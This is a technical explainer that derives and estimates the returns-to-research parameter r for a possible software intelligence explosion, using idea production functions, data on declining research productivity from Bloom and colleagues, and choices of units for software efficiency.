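Conversely, if A is proportional to N^r, then dA/dt is r·A·E/N. Since N is proportional to A^(1/r), dA/dt is proportional to E·A^(1−1/r), which is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 1/r. Assuming that doubling cumulative input always yields r doublings of software, however researchers spread their work over time, therefore means assuming that λ is 1. Eth and Davidson make this assumption in their growth curves, where ten people working for one month are equivalent to one person working for ten months. They acknowledge this in a note and call the assumption unrealistic.

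### Four ways to double cumulative input

λ may be below 1 not only because researchers duplicate work but also, as Chan and colleagues note, because they may struggle to divide the most valuable research into parts that can proceed in parallel. With λ = 0.6, 200 researchers add 200^0.6, or 24, to the integral in one year, while 100 researchers add 2 × 100^0.6, or 32, in two years. Both groups supply 200 researcher-years. N alone therefore no longer determines the software level, and the effect of doubling it depends on how the doubling comes about.

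The formulas below assume that early progress is negligible, meaning that A₀^β is small compared with A^β. This condition can take a long time to meet. With β = 0.5, software has to improve 100-fold before A₀^β is a tenth of A^β. Erdil and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell which starting date is early enough, because that depends on β, which the analyst is usually trying to find. They also doubt that many fields have followed the law with the same parameters since the very beginning.

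If a field had twice as many researchers at every date, E^λ would always be 2^λ times as large, and so would its integral. A^β would therefore be 2^λ times as large, and A would be 2^(λ/β) times as large. Doubling N in this way gives λ/β doublings of software.

If the same staff works at constant effort E for T years, the integral is E^λ·T. Doubling T doubles both N and the integral, which multiplies A by 2^(1/β), or 1/β doublings. λ doesn't affect the result because no more people are working at once, so there is no additional duplication.

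If research effort E has long grown at a constant rate g, then cumulative effort N equals E/g. At 20 percent a year, all the research ever done equals five years of work by the current staff. By the same reasoning, the integral of E^λ is E^λ/(λ·g). When E doubles, N also doubles, and the integral rises by a factor of 2^λ. This again gives λ/β doublings of software.

**The closed loop.** Here E = c·A, so cumulative input rises at the rate dN/dt = c·A. Dividing the idea production function by this rate gives the improvement in software per researcher-year:

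dA/dN = θ·c^(λ−1)·A^(λ−β)

If we collect the A terms on the left, integrate, and again ignore early progress, A^(1+β−λ) is proportional to N. Each doubling of N therefore gives 1/(1+β−λ) doublings of software, as long as λ − β is below 1.

The table compares these results for λ = 0.6 and three values of β.

| How cumulative input doubles | Doublings of software | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
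| Twice the staff for the same years | λ/β | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The same staff for twice as long | 1/β | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| A steadily growing staff | λ/β | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The closed loop | 1/(1+β−λ) | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Progress in the closed loop accelerates if λ > β, so a version of r has a threshold of 1 only if it equals 1 exactly when λ = β. Both λ/β and 1/(1+β−λ) meet this condition, but 1/β does not, because it equals 1 when β = 1, regardless of λ. In the last column, 1/β is 1.25 even though progress in the closed loop would slow down.

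When λ is above 1, 1/β understates λ/β rather than overstating it. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so 1/β is 0.99, just under the threshold of 1, but λ/β is 1.39 and progress accelerates. Estimating r from the long record of a team of constant size gives 1/β, which has to be multiplied by λ before it is compared with 1.

The gap is larger still when computing power for experiments is a separate input. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.3 for the exponent on research labor and 0.25 for β, which give their r of 1.2. But if the same staff worked for twice as long with the same computing power, software would double 1/0.25 = 4 times. Davidson and Houlden illustrate their cumulative definition by saying that 200 people working for a year supply twice as much input as 100 people working for a year. That example gives the intended 1.2, but a reader who doubled the input by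 having 100 people work for two years would get 4.

### Using the cumulative definition in the closed loop

Eth and Davidson calculate the speed of an explosion directly from their definition. If r = 0.7, doubling software requires 1/0.7, or 1.43, doublings of cumulative input, so cumulative input must grow by a factor of 2.69. Each doubling of software therefore requires 2.69 times as much work as the last. Twice as many AI researchers share that work, so it takes 2.69/2, or 1.35, times as long. If r = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

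This arithmetic is correct for any λ if r is the closed-loop value, 1/(1+β−λ), because then 1/r − 1 equals β − λ. But estimating r from data on a growing human workforce gives λ/β, which equals the closed-loop value only if λ = 1 or λ = β.

In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r = λ/β = 1.2. Eth and Davidson's formula then makes each doubling take 89 percent as long as the one before, but the correct figure is 93 percent. If the first doubling takes a month, software diverges after about 9 months at 89 percent and about 15 months at 93 percent. Including λ in the exponent, as in 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), gives the correct figure.

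When λ is between 0 and 1, the closed-loop value lies between 1 and λ/β. Duplication therefore slows an explosion and makes a fizzle more gradual, but it does not turn one into the other if λ/β stays the same. Eth and Davidson similarly note that including duplication in the model would bring the paths for both high and low values of r closer to the path for r = 1. They expect AI systems to duplicate less work than people do, since copies of a system could share memories or databases.

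A cumulative definition can also work for any positive λ if it measures research net of duplication, as the integral of E^λ. In the closed loop, the growth rate of software is k·A^(λ−β), and once early progress is negligible, A^β is proportional to this integral. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the integral raised to the power λ/β − 1, or r − 1. Tadepalli derives a version of this result for a model with partial automation. With r = 1.2, doubling the integral multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15 percent. However, calculating this input requires knowing λ, whereas anyone with staff records can add up researcher-years.

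If λ − β reaches 1, the ratio λ/β is still well defined, but the number of software doublings per doubling of researcher-years is no longer constant. In Solomonoff's example, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last and has twice the research labor, so every doubling takes the same amount of work. Each doubling of researcher-years therefore produces more software doublings than the one before.

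### The immediate effect of a larger staff

Doubling the staff immediately multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^λ, a 52 percent increase if λ = 0.6. This effect depends on λ alone, so none of these values measures it. Davidson and Houlden use a separate symbol, p, for the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel research labor doubles. Their median p of 0.3 corresponds to a 23 percent increase in pace. That median is compatible with their r of 1.2, so a p below 1 is not evidence against an explosion.

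The integrated law shows how the immediate effect turns into the long-run one. Suppose two identical labs, starting from almost nothing, have each employed 100 researchers for ten years, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and A^0.5 has grown by one unit a year in both. One lab then doubles its staff to 200 while the other stays at 100. In the larger lab, A^0.5 now grows by 1.52 units a year.

| Years after the doubling | A^0.5, 100 researchers | A^0.5, 200 researchers | Ratio of software levels | Doublings gained |
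|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 11.5 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 20 | 25.2 | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 110 | 161.6 | 2.16 | 1.11 |
| In the limit | – | – | 2.30 | 1.20 |

An experimenter who doubled a team would find 0.13 doublings per doubling of staff by comparing software levels a year later, or 0.6 by comparing the pace of progress on the first day. They would find the r of 1.2 only once the work done since the expansion far exceeded the work done before it. That takes a long time here because the staff is constant. When both labs keep growing, recent work makes up more of the total and the early years matter less.

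### When staff growth is not steady

Davidson and Houlden define r by cumulative input, N, but propose to measure it by counting how many times software has doubled each time the researcher population has doubled. This substitution is valid if the researcher population has grown at a constant rate, because N then grows at the same rate. If hiring has recently accelerated, N grows more slowly than the population, because it includes the years when the staff was small.

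The size of the resulting error is easiest to calculate in log points, where one log point is a change of 1 in the natural logarithm of a quantity. Growth of 0.20 log points a year multiplies a quantity by e^0.20, or 1.22, each year, and growth of 0.86 multiplies it by 2.36. Unlike percentage changes, log points can be added across years, so three years at 0.86 total 2.58 log points. Dividing log points by 0.69 gives the number of doublings.

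In a constructed example, a field's research staff grows by 0.20 log points a year for a long time and reaches 100, then grows by 0.86 a year for three years. Over those three years, software grows by an average of 0.92 a year, and λ is 1. The 0.86 and 0.92 rates are the baseline values for lab staff and AI efficiency in Tadepalli's calibration, which treats both as constant, as published estimates of this kind usually do. The 0.20 rate is invented.

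Dividing software growth by staff growth gives 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07, barely above the threshold. But the field had 100/0.20, or 500, researcher-years behind it when the surge began. The surge adds

100 × (e^2.58 − 1)/0.86 ≈ 1,418

researcher-years, for a total of 1,918. Cumulative input has therefore risen by a factor of 3.84, or 1.34 log points, in three years. That is about 0.45 a year, roughly half the growth rate of the staff. Dividing 0.92 by this rate gives an r of about 2.05. Because λ is 1, the integrated law makes this the correct value, and β is 1/2.05, or 0.49.

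The law also implies that software could not have grown at a constant 0.92 a year during the surge. With λ = 1, software's growth rate is r·E/N, which rises as the current staff grows relative to past work.

| Years into the surge | Staff | Cumulative researcher-years | Software level | Software growth, log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 236 | 659 | 1.8 | 0.74 |
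| 2 | 558 | 1,033 | 4.4 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1,320 | 1,918 | 15.8 | 1.41 |

If the staff kept growing by 0.86 a year, software growth would approach 2.05 × 0.86, or about 1.77. Dividing software growth by staff growth would give the right answer, 2.05, only once software growth was close to 1.77.

In a closed loop, each doubling of software would take 96 percent as long as the last if r = 1.07, but only 70 percent as long if r = 2.05.

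The correct value of r depends heavily on the years before the surge, when records are often worst. If staff had grown at a rate of 0.40 a year before the surge instead of 0.20, the field would have accumulated only 250 researcher-years by the time it began, and the same software growth would imply an r of 1.45.

The result also depends on λ. If λ were 0.6, the integral of E^0.6 would rise by only 0.62 log points over the surge, so β would be 0.62/2.76, or 0.225, and λ/β would be 2.67. Even dividing by the growth of researcher-years would then be wrong, because the correct divisor is 1/λ times the growth of the integral of E^λ.

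Erdil and colleagues show that dividing the growth rates works well if research effort never falls and λ is large. The integral then depends almost entirely on the latest years, because they have the most researchers. With λ = 3, the data in the example would imply an r of 1.32, much closer to the simple ratio of 1.07. But λ = 3 would also mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress eight times as fast.

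In a young field, the simple ratio can be too high rather than too low. If a field began three years ago and its staff has grown by 0.20 log points a year since then, cumulative input is now growing by 0.44 log points a year, because little earlier work has accumulated. Erdil and colleagues found an error in this direction for the chess program Stockfish, where dividing the growth rates gave an r of 2.4 and fitting the whole law gave 0.83. Their fitted exponents suggest a similar explanation, since they imply that Stockfish had much less research behind it at the start of the data than steady growth would have produced. In the extreme case, a team of constant size keeps improving its software, so staff growth is zero and the simple ratio is infinite.

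In principle, an analyst who knows λ can avoid reconstructing a field's early history by measuring how the growth rate of software itself changes. Before the assumption of steady growth, the law reads

(growth rate of g_A) = λ·g_E − β·g_A

Dividing software growth by staff growth is equivalent to setting the left side to zero. In the constructed example, software growth rises from 0.41 to 1.41, an average rise of 0.41 log points a year. Solving for β gives (0.86 − 0.41)/0.92, or 0.49, and r is again 2.05. The numerator, 0.45, is the rate at which growth per researcher declines. Nicholas Bloom and coauthors use this rate to measure whether ideas are getting harder to find.

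## Converting research-productivity decline rates into r

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how fast research productivity, which they define as growth per researcher, declined in computer chips, crops, medicine, publicly traded firms and the US economy as a whole. If 1,000 researchers once sustained growth of 5 percent a year in some technology, and the same growth now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues found it falling nearly everywhere they looked. To turn one of their decline rates into an r, we also need to know how fast the technology improved over the same period.

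### Counting researchers by dividing spending by wages

In this literature, an "idea" is a proportional improvement, such as one that raises crop yields by one percent. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) concede in the working-paper version that this is a convenient definition, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

Research effort is harder to measure, because most records give spending rather than people. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the average earnings of US men with at least four years of college, which they use as the wage of skilled workers. A lab that spends $10 million a year when such a worker earns $100,000 has 100 effective researchers. If the budget and the wage both double, it still has 100. Without this step, research would seem to become less productive whenever wages rose.

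The number of effective researchers is the number of people a research budget could hire if all of it went to wages, although real labs also buy equipment. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, explains why Romer-style theory still predicts constant research productivity on this measure. Equipment gets better or cheaper as the economy grows, so a budget for 100 effective researchers buys better tools than it used to. Under the usual assumptions, the better tools are just enough to keep the growth rate constant.

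The best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola and dozens of other firms. For conglomerates, they counted only a share of the spending, based on how many of the firm's patents concerned semiconductors. Between 1971 and 2014 the growth rate stayed about the same, while the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

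The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. In slides on the same work, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) report a fall by a factor of 8 for a narrow count of the industry's research and by a factor of 347 for Intel alone. Intel was three years old in 1971, so its research started from almost nothing. Erdil and colleagues warn of this problem in young fields, where a narrow measure of research can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

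### Dividing growth by the decline rate

Suppose first that λ = 1. The idea production function is then g_A = θ·E·A^(−β), and dividing by research effort E gives research productivity, P:

P = θ·A^(−β)

Research productivity now depends only on the level of the technology. Taking logarithms and differentiating, as in the derivation of steady growth, gives P's growth rate as −β·g_A. If d is the rate at which research productivity declines, then

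d = β·g_A

and since r is 1/β when λ = 1,

r = g_A/d

r is above 1 if research productivity falls more slowly than the technology improves. Chip density grew 35% a year while research productivity fell 6.8% a year, which gives an r of about 5.1 (35/6.8). Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled more than 21 times, while effective researchers doubled just over four times.

For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues measure technology by total factor productivity. Since the 1930s, effective research has risen 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.6 percent a year, so r is about 0.32.

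Halving and doubling times give the same r. Research productivity falling at 5.1 percent a year halves every 13.6 years, and total factor productivity growing at 1.64 percent a year doubles every 42 years. Since r is the number of times the technology doubles while research productivity halves once, it equals 13.6 divided by 42, or 0.32.

When λ = 1, the conversion doesn't require steady growth, so the decline rate gave the correct r even in the constructed example of a field whose hiring surged.

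### What changes when λ is not 1

If researchers duplicate each other's work, research productivity can fall for a second reason. Dividing the full idea production function by E leaves

P = θ·E^(λ−1)·A^(−β)

and the decline rate becomes

d = β·g_A + (1 − λ)·g_E

The second term is the loss from crowding. If λ is below 1 and a field's staff is growing, its research productivity falls even when β = 0 and ideas never get harder to find.

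Bloom and colleagues report a β for each technology, which they calculate as d/g_A. We can call this reported number b, to keep it apart from the β of the full equation. In steady growth g_E equals (β/λ)·g_A, and substituting this gives

d = β·g_A + (1 − λ)·(β/λ)·g_A = (β/λ)·g_A

so b is β/λ, and its reciprocal is r whatever the value of λ. An analyst who prefers λ = 0.75 to λ = 1 must reduce β by the same proportion to match the same data, and the ratio stays where it was. In the 2018 slides, Bloom and colleagues make an equivalent point. They say that a statement such as "we have to double research effort every 13 years to maintain constant growth" does not depend on λ. They chose λ = 1 partly because economists have not agreed on its value.

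A common mistake would be to use b from the paper's table as β alongside a λ from another source. This would count the crowding twice. With b = 3.1 and λ = 0.75, it would give an r of 0.24 instead of 0.32.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy, which gives an r of 0.31. This is very close to 0.32, but the small difference has a cause besides rounding. In exactly steady growth, β would be 0.75 × 3.1, or about 2.3. US growth was not quite steady, however. Research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year while effort rose by only 4.3, so the growth rate of total factor productivity itself fell by about 0.8 percent a year. (That is a fall from, say, 2 percent to 1.984, not to 1.2.) Solving the law of motion for β with λ = 0.75 then gives

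β = (0.75 × 4.3 + 0.8)/1.64 ≈ 2.45

and r is again 0.31.

Bloom and colleagues mostly report the reciprocal of r. In their 2017 working paper, they name β the "extent of diminishing returns" and write the steady-growth relation as research growth divided by β. Their law of motion contains no λ. Erdil and colleagues credit them with calling λ/β the "returns to research effort", but that name seems to come from later authors, although the relation behind it is in the working paper.

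### The estimates for each technology

The table shows the reported values converted into r. The last column uses a robustness check from the article's *Online Appendix* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019). The check assumes that skilled wages grew one percentage point a year faster than the earnings data indicate. For crops, the narrow measure of research includes only work on better seeds, and the broad measure adds work on crop protection, such as pesticides.

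| Technology | Yearly fall in research productivity | b | r = 1/b | r with faster wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Chip density | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Corn, narrow | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Corn, broad | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Soybeans, narrow | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Soybeans, broad | 4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Cotton, narrow | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
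| Cotton, broad | rose 1.3% | −0.9 | – | – |
| Wheat, narrow | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Wheat, broad | 3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| New drugs | 3.5% | – | – | – |
| Cancer, per clinical trial | 5.7% | – | – | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 7.2% | – | – | – |
| Firms, sales | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Firms, market value | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Firms, employment | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
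| Firms, sales per worker | 4.5% | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.25 |

The second decimal place of r is not reliable, because most of the reported values of b have only one decimal place. For the whole economy, the 2017 summary table had a decline of 5.3 percent and a b of 3.4, which would make r 0.29. The row above uses the 5.1 percent decline that Bloom and colleagues give elsewhere and the 1.64 percent growth rate implied by the appendix, where a decline of 4.1 percent corresponds to a b of 2.5.

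The broad cotton row has no r because research productivity rose, making β negative. When β is negative, the condition to check is λ > β, which cotton meets on this measure.

The medical rows have no b because Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved or in the number of new drugs. Neither is a proportional growth rate, so b would depend on the units. US life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade rather than by a steady percentage.

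Chips are far above the threshold of 1 and crops are well below it, whichever wage series is used. The choice matters for the firms because they are close to 1. With faster wage growth, their r for sales per worker rises from 0.91 to 1.25. Bloom and colleagues make this adjustment because the average graduate may be less talented than before, as more people go to college. If so, pay for an equally able person has risen faster than average graduate pay, and a given budget buys less research than the baseline assumes.

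The firm estimates also depend on the method. The simple ratio of growth rates, which Erdil and colleagues attribute to Bloom and colleagues, agrees with the decline-rate method only when growth is steady. Firms in the sales row increased their effective research by 6.7 percent a year, and the table implies that their sales grew by about 10 percent a year. The simple ratio is therefore 1.5, while the decline-rate method gives 0.91. The two differ because sales growth slowed over the period. The simple ratio is above 1 in all four firm rows.

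If λ = 1 and harder research caused the slowdown, 0.91 is right. But sales depend on much besides research, and Bloom and colleagues included only firms with positive growth, so they may have selected some firms during an unusually good decade that could not last. These four rows are therefore weak evidence about whether r is above or below the threshold.

For the whole economy, the simple ratio gives 0.38. Erdil and colleagues' case study of US productivity puts r lower, at about 0.25. Part of the difficulty is that economists have to infer total factor productivity from a model, and the result depends on what the model includes. If some past growth came from moving workers and capital to better uses, for example, less of it came from ideas, and r is lower. Erdil and colleagues also report that in many fields no available measure of research effort explains the data significantly better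 than assuming that effort has no effect. Nobody believes that assumption, but the finding means that such estimates depend mostly on the ratio of two trends, though 0.25, 0.32 and 0.38 are all well below 1.

### Why falling research productivity does not settle the question for AI

Research productivity can fall sharply even when r is high, so the fact that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't show that AI systems that took over research would soon slow down. In the chip figures, research productivity fell 18-fold and r was still about 5. Bloom and colleagues use the same figures to ask why firms invested so much in a field where research productivity falls so quickly, and they answer that the heavy investment is why it falls quickly. Each doubling of chip density made research only slightly harder, but there were a great many doublings.

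In steady growth, research productivity declines at the same rate that research effort grows. The 5 to 7 percent annual decline found in many fields therefore mostly reflects how fast research effort grew in those fields. Estimating r also requires knowing how much the technology improved over the same period.

What's New Under the Sun gives an example of cooks inventing recipes that happens to fall exactly on the threshold. Each cook invents one recipe a year, however many recipes already exist. With one cook, the stock of recipes grows 10 percent a year when there are 10 recipes and 1 percent when there are 100, so research productivity falls by a factor of ten even though inventing a recipe is no harder in absolute terms. Here λ = 1 and β = 1, so r = 1. If the number of cooks rose in proportion to the number of recipes, as in the closed loop, the stock of recipes would grow at a constant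 proportional rate. If research productivity fell more slowly than this as recipes accumulated, growth in the closed loop would accelerate.

Another problem with applying the table to AI is that an effective researcher includes equipment as well as labor. The closed loop adds AI researchers on fixed hardware, so the relevant r is the one for labor alone. Suppose the research input equals labor^α × equipment^(1−α), with α = 0.6. Doubling only the labor multiplies the input by 2^0.6, so an r of 5.1 for the whole input becomes 0.6 × 5.1, or about 3.1, for labor.

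Even 3.1 is too high if equipment got cheaper relative to wages. Suppose its relative price fell by 5 percent a year while the division of the budget stayed constant. Equipment would then have grown 5 percentage points a year faster than labor, and the total chip research input would have grown by 6.8 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.8 percent a year. That gives an r of 35/8.8, or about 4.0, and an r for labor of about 2.4. The 0.6 and the 5 percent are invented, but any fall in the relative price of equipment lowers r. The same correction would push the r for the whole economy, which is already low, further below 1.

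The whole-economy figure is also a poor guide to software because r varies so much across the table. The highest value is more than 30 times the lowest. An average over airplanes, hospitals and retail may not apply to a field where discoveries take the form of code that anyone can copy at once. Chips are probably a closer comparison than corn, though that is only a judgment about how similar the fields are. What's New Under the Sun cites a 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, later one of Erdil's coauthors, that found falling research productivity in three areas of machine learning, including computer vision. Research effort there rose about tenfold with no visible speedup in progress on benchmarks. As with chips, r can't be determined until someone decides what counts as a doubling of the technology.

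A low r for the economy also does not rule out a period of very fast progress, because research effort can grow for reasons outside the loop, such as the construction of more data centers. If r is 0.32, a hundred years of US productivity growth at 1.64 percent a year would require research effort to rise about 160-fold. Achieving this in ten years would require effort to grow by about 51 log points, or two-thirds, each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply more than that. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labor is growing over 500 times faster than that of humans, and conclude that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

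### Objections to the inference from falling research productivity

Some critics doubt that research productivity fell at all, often because they think Bloom and colleagues measured the wrong output. Much crop research aims at resistance to drought or pests, which may not show up in yields. What's New Under the Sun replies that corn research rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, so the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent to keep research productivity constant. Bui (2025), in a presentation also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, summarizes a similar defense from the 2020 article. Research inputs double every 10 to 15 years, so constant research productivity would require true growth rates to double just as often, and nobody has observed this. An error of constant size, such as missing one point of growth every year, would not change the conclusion.

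Measurement error would change r, however. If true US growth had been about 4.6 percent a year instead of 1.6, research productivity would still have declined, but r would be 1. An error of three points a year over eight decades is hard to believe, so measurement error probably doesn't explain the low r for the economy as a whole. It probably doesn't explain the low r for corn either, since on the narrow measure, the share of seed research aimed at yields would have had to fall by about 97 percent in forty years for r to reach 1. For the firms, whose r is already near 1, a small error of constant size would be enough to bring it to 1. The claim that research productivity is falling is therefore easier to defend than any particular value of r.

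Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, make the more fundamental objection that Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues instead count patents, using census records of all US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, as did measures that give more weight to highly cited or groundbreaking patents. The elasticity of a firm's patents with respect to its research spending nearly doubled, from 0.26 to 0.48. Firms with faster growth in patents also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. However, the growth that firms achieved after allowing for their patents declined.

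These results conflict with the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" more than they conflict with a low r. Suppose each researcher produces the same number of patents every year, so the stock of patents is proportional to cumulative research, and every doubling of that stock raises productivity by, say, 25 percent, which is about 0.32 doublings. Patents are then no harder to find, and their link to productivity is steady. But productivity doubles only 0.32 times for each doubling of cumulative research, so r is 0.32, and research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it falls just as they report. The two groups count ideas differently, since a patent adds one item to a stock, while an idea in Bloom and colleagues' sense is a percentage improvement.

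The rise in patents per dollar is consistent with the same r if each doubling of patents produced a smaller gain. Fort and colleagues' claim that other forces held growth back could raise r. But by Bloom and colleagues' figures, slower growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 in the 41-fold fall in research productivity, and rising research effort accounts for the other factor of 23. If outside forces caused all of the slowdown, r would be about 0.38 at the same average growth. For r to reach 1, those forces would have had to offset most of the growth that research produced throughout the period. Fort and colleagues also note that patents cover only some ideas, and that their elasticities are not causal estimates.

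A related dispute is about the ability of the additional researchers. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that research productivity falls when more people with different abilities choose research over production, and that such declines are temporary. If they are right, r would be higher for the closed loop, because copying an AI system does not lower the average ability of the workforce, and a β that partly reflects less able recruits would overstate how quickly AI researchers run into harder problems. The faster-wage adjustment is a crude way to allow for declining ability, and it raises r for the whole economy only from 0.32 to 0.40.

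The value of r may also change over time. Fort and colleagues rightly object that Bloom and colleagues can always match the data by choosing a suitable β for each sector and period, whereas the law of motion treats β as fixed. A value calculated from one decline rate and one growth rate fits those two numbers by construction, so the fit does not test the law. The medical data suggest that the law is sometimes wrong, since research productivity for cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. In manufacturing, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the elasticity of total factor productivity with respect to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. That elasticity is similar in kind to r. If r rose along with it, an average over four decades understates the r of recent research, which is the value a closed loop would start from.

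## Choosing the units in which software is measured

AI software has no obvious unit of measurement, unlike chip density or crop yields. One analyst might say that software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system, and another when training an equally good system takes half as much computing power. Both could study the same lab over the same years without error and still report values of r that differ by a factor of two.

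Multiplying a measure by a constant changes θ but leaves r the same. However, r differs between two measures when one is a power of the other. For example, a square's area doubles twice each time its side doubles.

### How r changes with the units

Let A be whatever measure an analyst has chosen, and let B be the research labor that a fixed stock of hardware can supply. Suppose B = A^m. The conversion exponent m is the percentage rise in effective research labor from a 1 percent rise in A. B then grows m times as fast as A, and because A^(−β) equals B^(−β/m), the law of motion becomes

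(1/B)·dB/dt = m·θ·E^λ·B^(−β/m)

This is the same law with a new constant and with β/m in place of β. λ does not change, because it depends on how researchers work together, not on the units chosen for software. The returns to research effort are now λ/(β/m) = m·r. Each doubling of research effort still produces r doublings of A, and each doubling of A is equivalent to m doublings of research labor.

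In the closed loop, research effort is proportional to B, not to A, so growth accelerates if m·r is above 1. The threshold for r in the analyst's own units is therefore 1/m, which equals 1 only if A already measures research labor.

Suppose A is training efficiency, λ = 0.8, β = 1, and each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of research labor. Then r is 0.8 in units of training efficiency and 1.6 in units of labor. The table shows the closed loop in both units, with training efficiency initially growing at 30 percent a year.

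| Year | Training efficiency | Its growth rate | Research labor | Its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 47% | 4.4 | 94% |
| 4 | 8.3 | 107% | 70 | 214% |
| 5 | 46 | 300% | 2,150 | 600% |

Both columns go to infinity after 5.6 years because they describe the same scenario. An analyst who compared the 0.8 with a threshold of 1 would have wrongly expected growth in training efficiency to fall from 30 to 23 percent by year 5.

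The starting growth rate needs converting too. Davidson and Houlden assume that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, which they convert to a doubling every three months when software is measured in parallel copies. Someone who converted r but kept the six-month doubling time would put every later date twice as far away.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, made this kind of conversion when estimating r, in a reply to a user called deep (listed under *All of deep's Comments + Replies*). The commenter first assumed that labor efficiency rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, but later thought it more likely to rise with the square of algorithmic efficiency. This change raises the estimate of r from 0.9 to 1.8 on the same data.

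Tadepalli observes that the technology level "has no natural units", so data can determine the combination m·λ/β but not β separately. In steady growth, this combination equals the growth rate of research labor per unit of hardware divided by the growth rate of research effort. An analyst who could measure research labor per unit of hardware directly would not need to know m.

### Inference efficiency

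Inference means running a trained model. Inference efficiency doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable model, so m is 1 almost by definition. Chan and colleagues say this measure corresponds most directly to the size of an automated workforce, and Tadepalli relies on it more than on any other.

One complication is that a developer could use a gain in inference efficiency to run each copy faster instead of running more copies. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with λ = 0.6 and a labor exponent of 0.5, having 30 times as many AI researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having the same number think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, because faster thinking doesn't add duplicated work. Doubling speed is therefore worth 1/λ, or 1.67, doublings of the number of copies, so m would be 1.67 if all gains in inference efficiency went into speed.

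Researchers also have to choose which level of ability to hold fixed. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running language models fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on which milestone the models had to reach. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. A 9-fold fall is 3.2 doublings and a 900-fold fall is 9.8, so the choice of milestone could change r by a factor of three.

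Most importantly, inference efficiency leaves out improvements in model quality. It would rise sharply if a lab learned to run last year's model at a tenth of the cost, but it might not rise at all if the lab built a much better model with the same running cost.

### Training efficiency

Training efficiency doubles when a model can be trained to a given level with half as much computing power. Most estimates of r use this measure, including those in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which are the source of Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01. But reducing the computing power needed for training does not in itself supply any research labor. The appropriate value of m depends on what else changes as training efficiency improves.

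The computation needed to run the model may change. According to a 2022 DeepMind paper, usually called the Chinchilla paper, a developer with a fixed computing budget should increase a model's size and its training data in the same proportion. Suppose a new technique achieves the old performance with a model half the size. Each piece of training data then takes half as much computation, and the model needs half as much data, so training takes a quarter as much computation as before. Running the model takes half as much. Training efficiency has doubled twice and inference efficiency once, so m is 0.5.

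Other techniques make training and running more efficient by the same factor, for an m of 1. Still others, such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, mainly make running more efficient. Eth and Davidson conclude that the two efficiencies probably grow at roughly similar rates. The direct evidence is old and limited. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the computing power needed to run an image recognition system as good as AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, fell 18-fold in five years. Running efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months, against 16 months for training efficiency. OpenAI warns that it had only a few data points on a few tasks.

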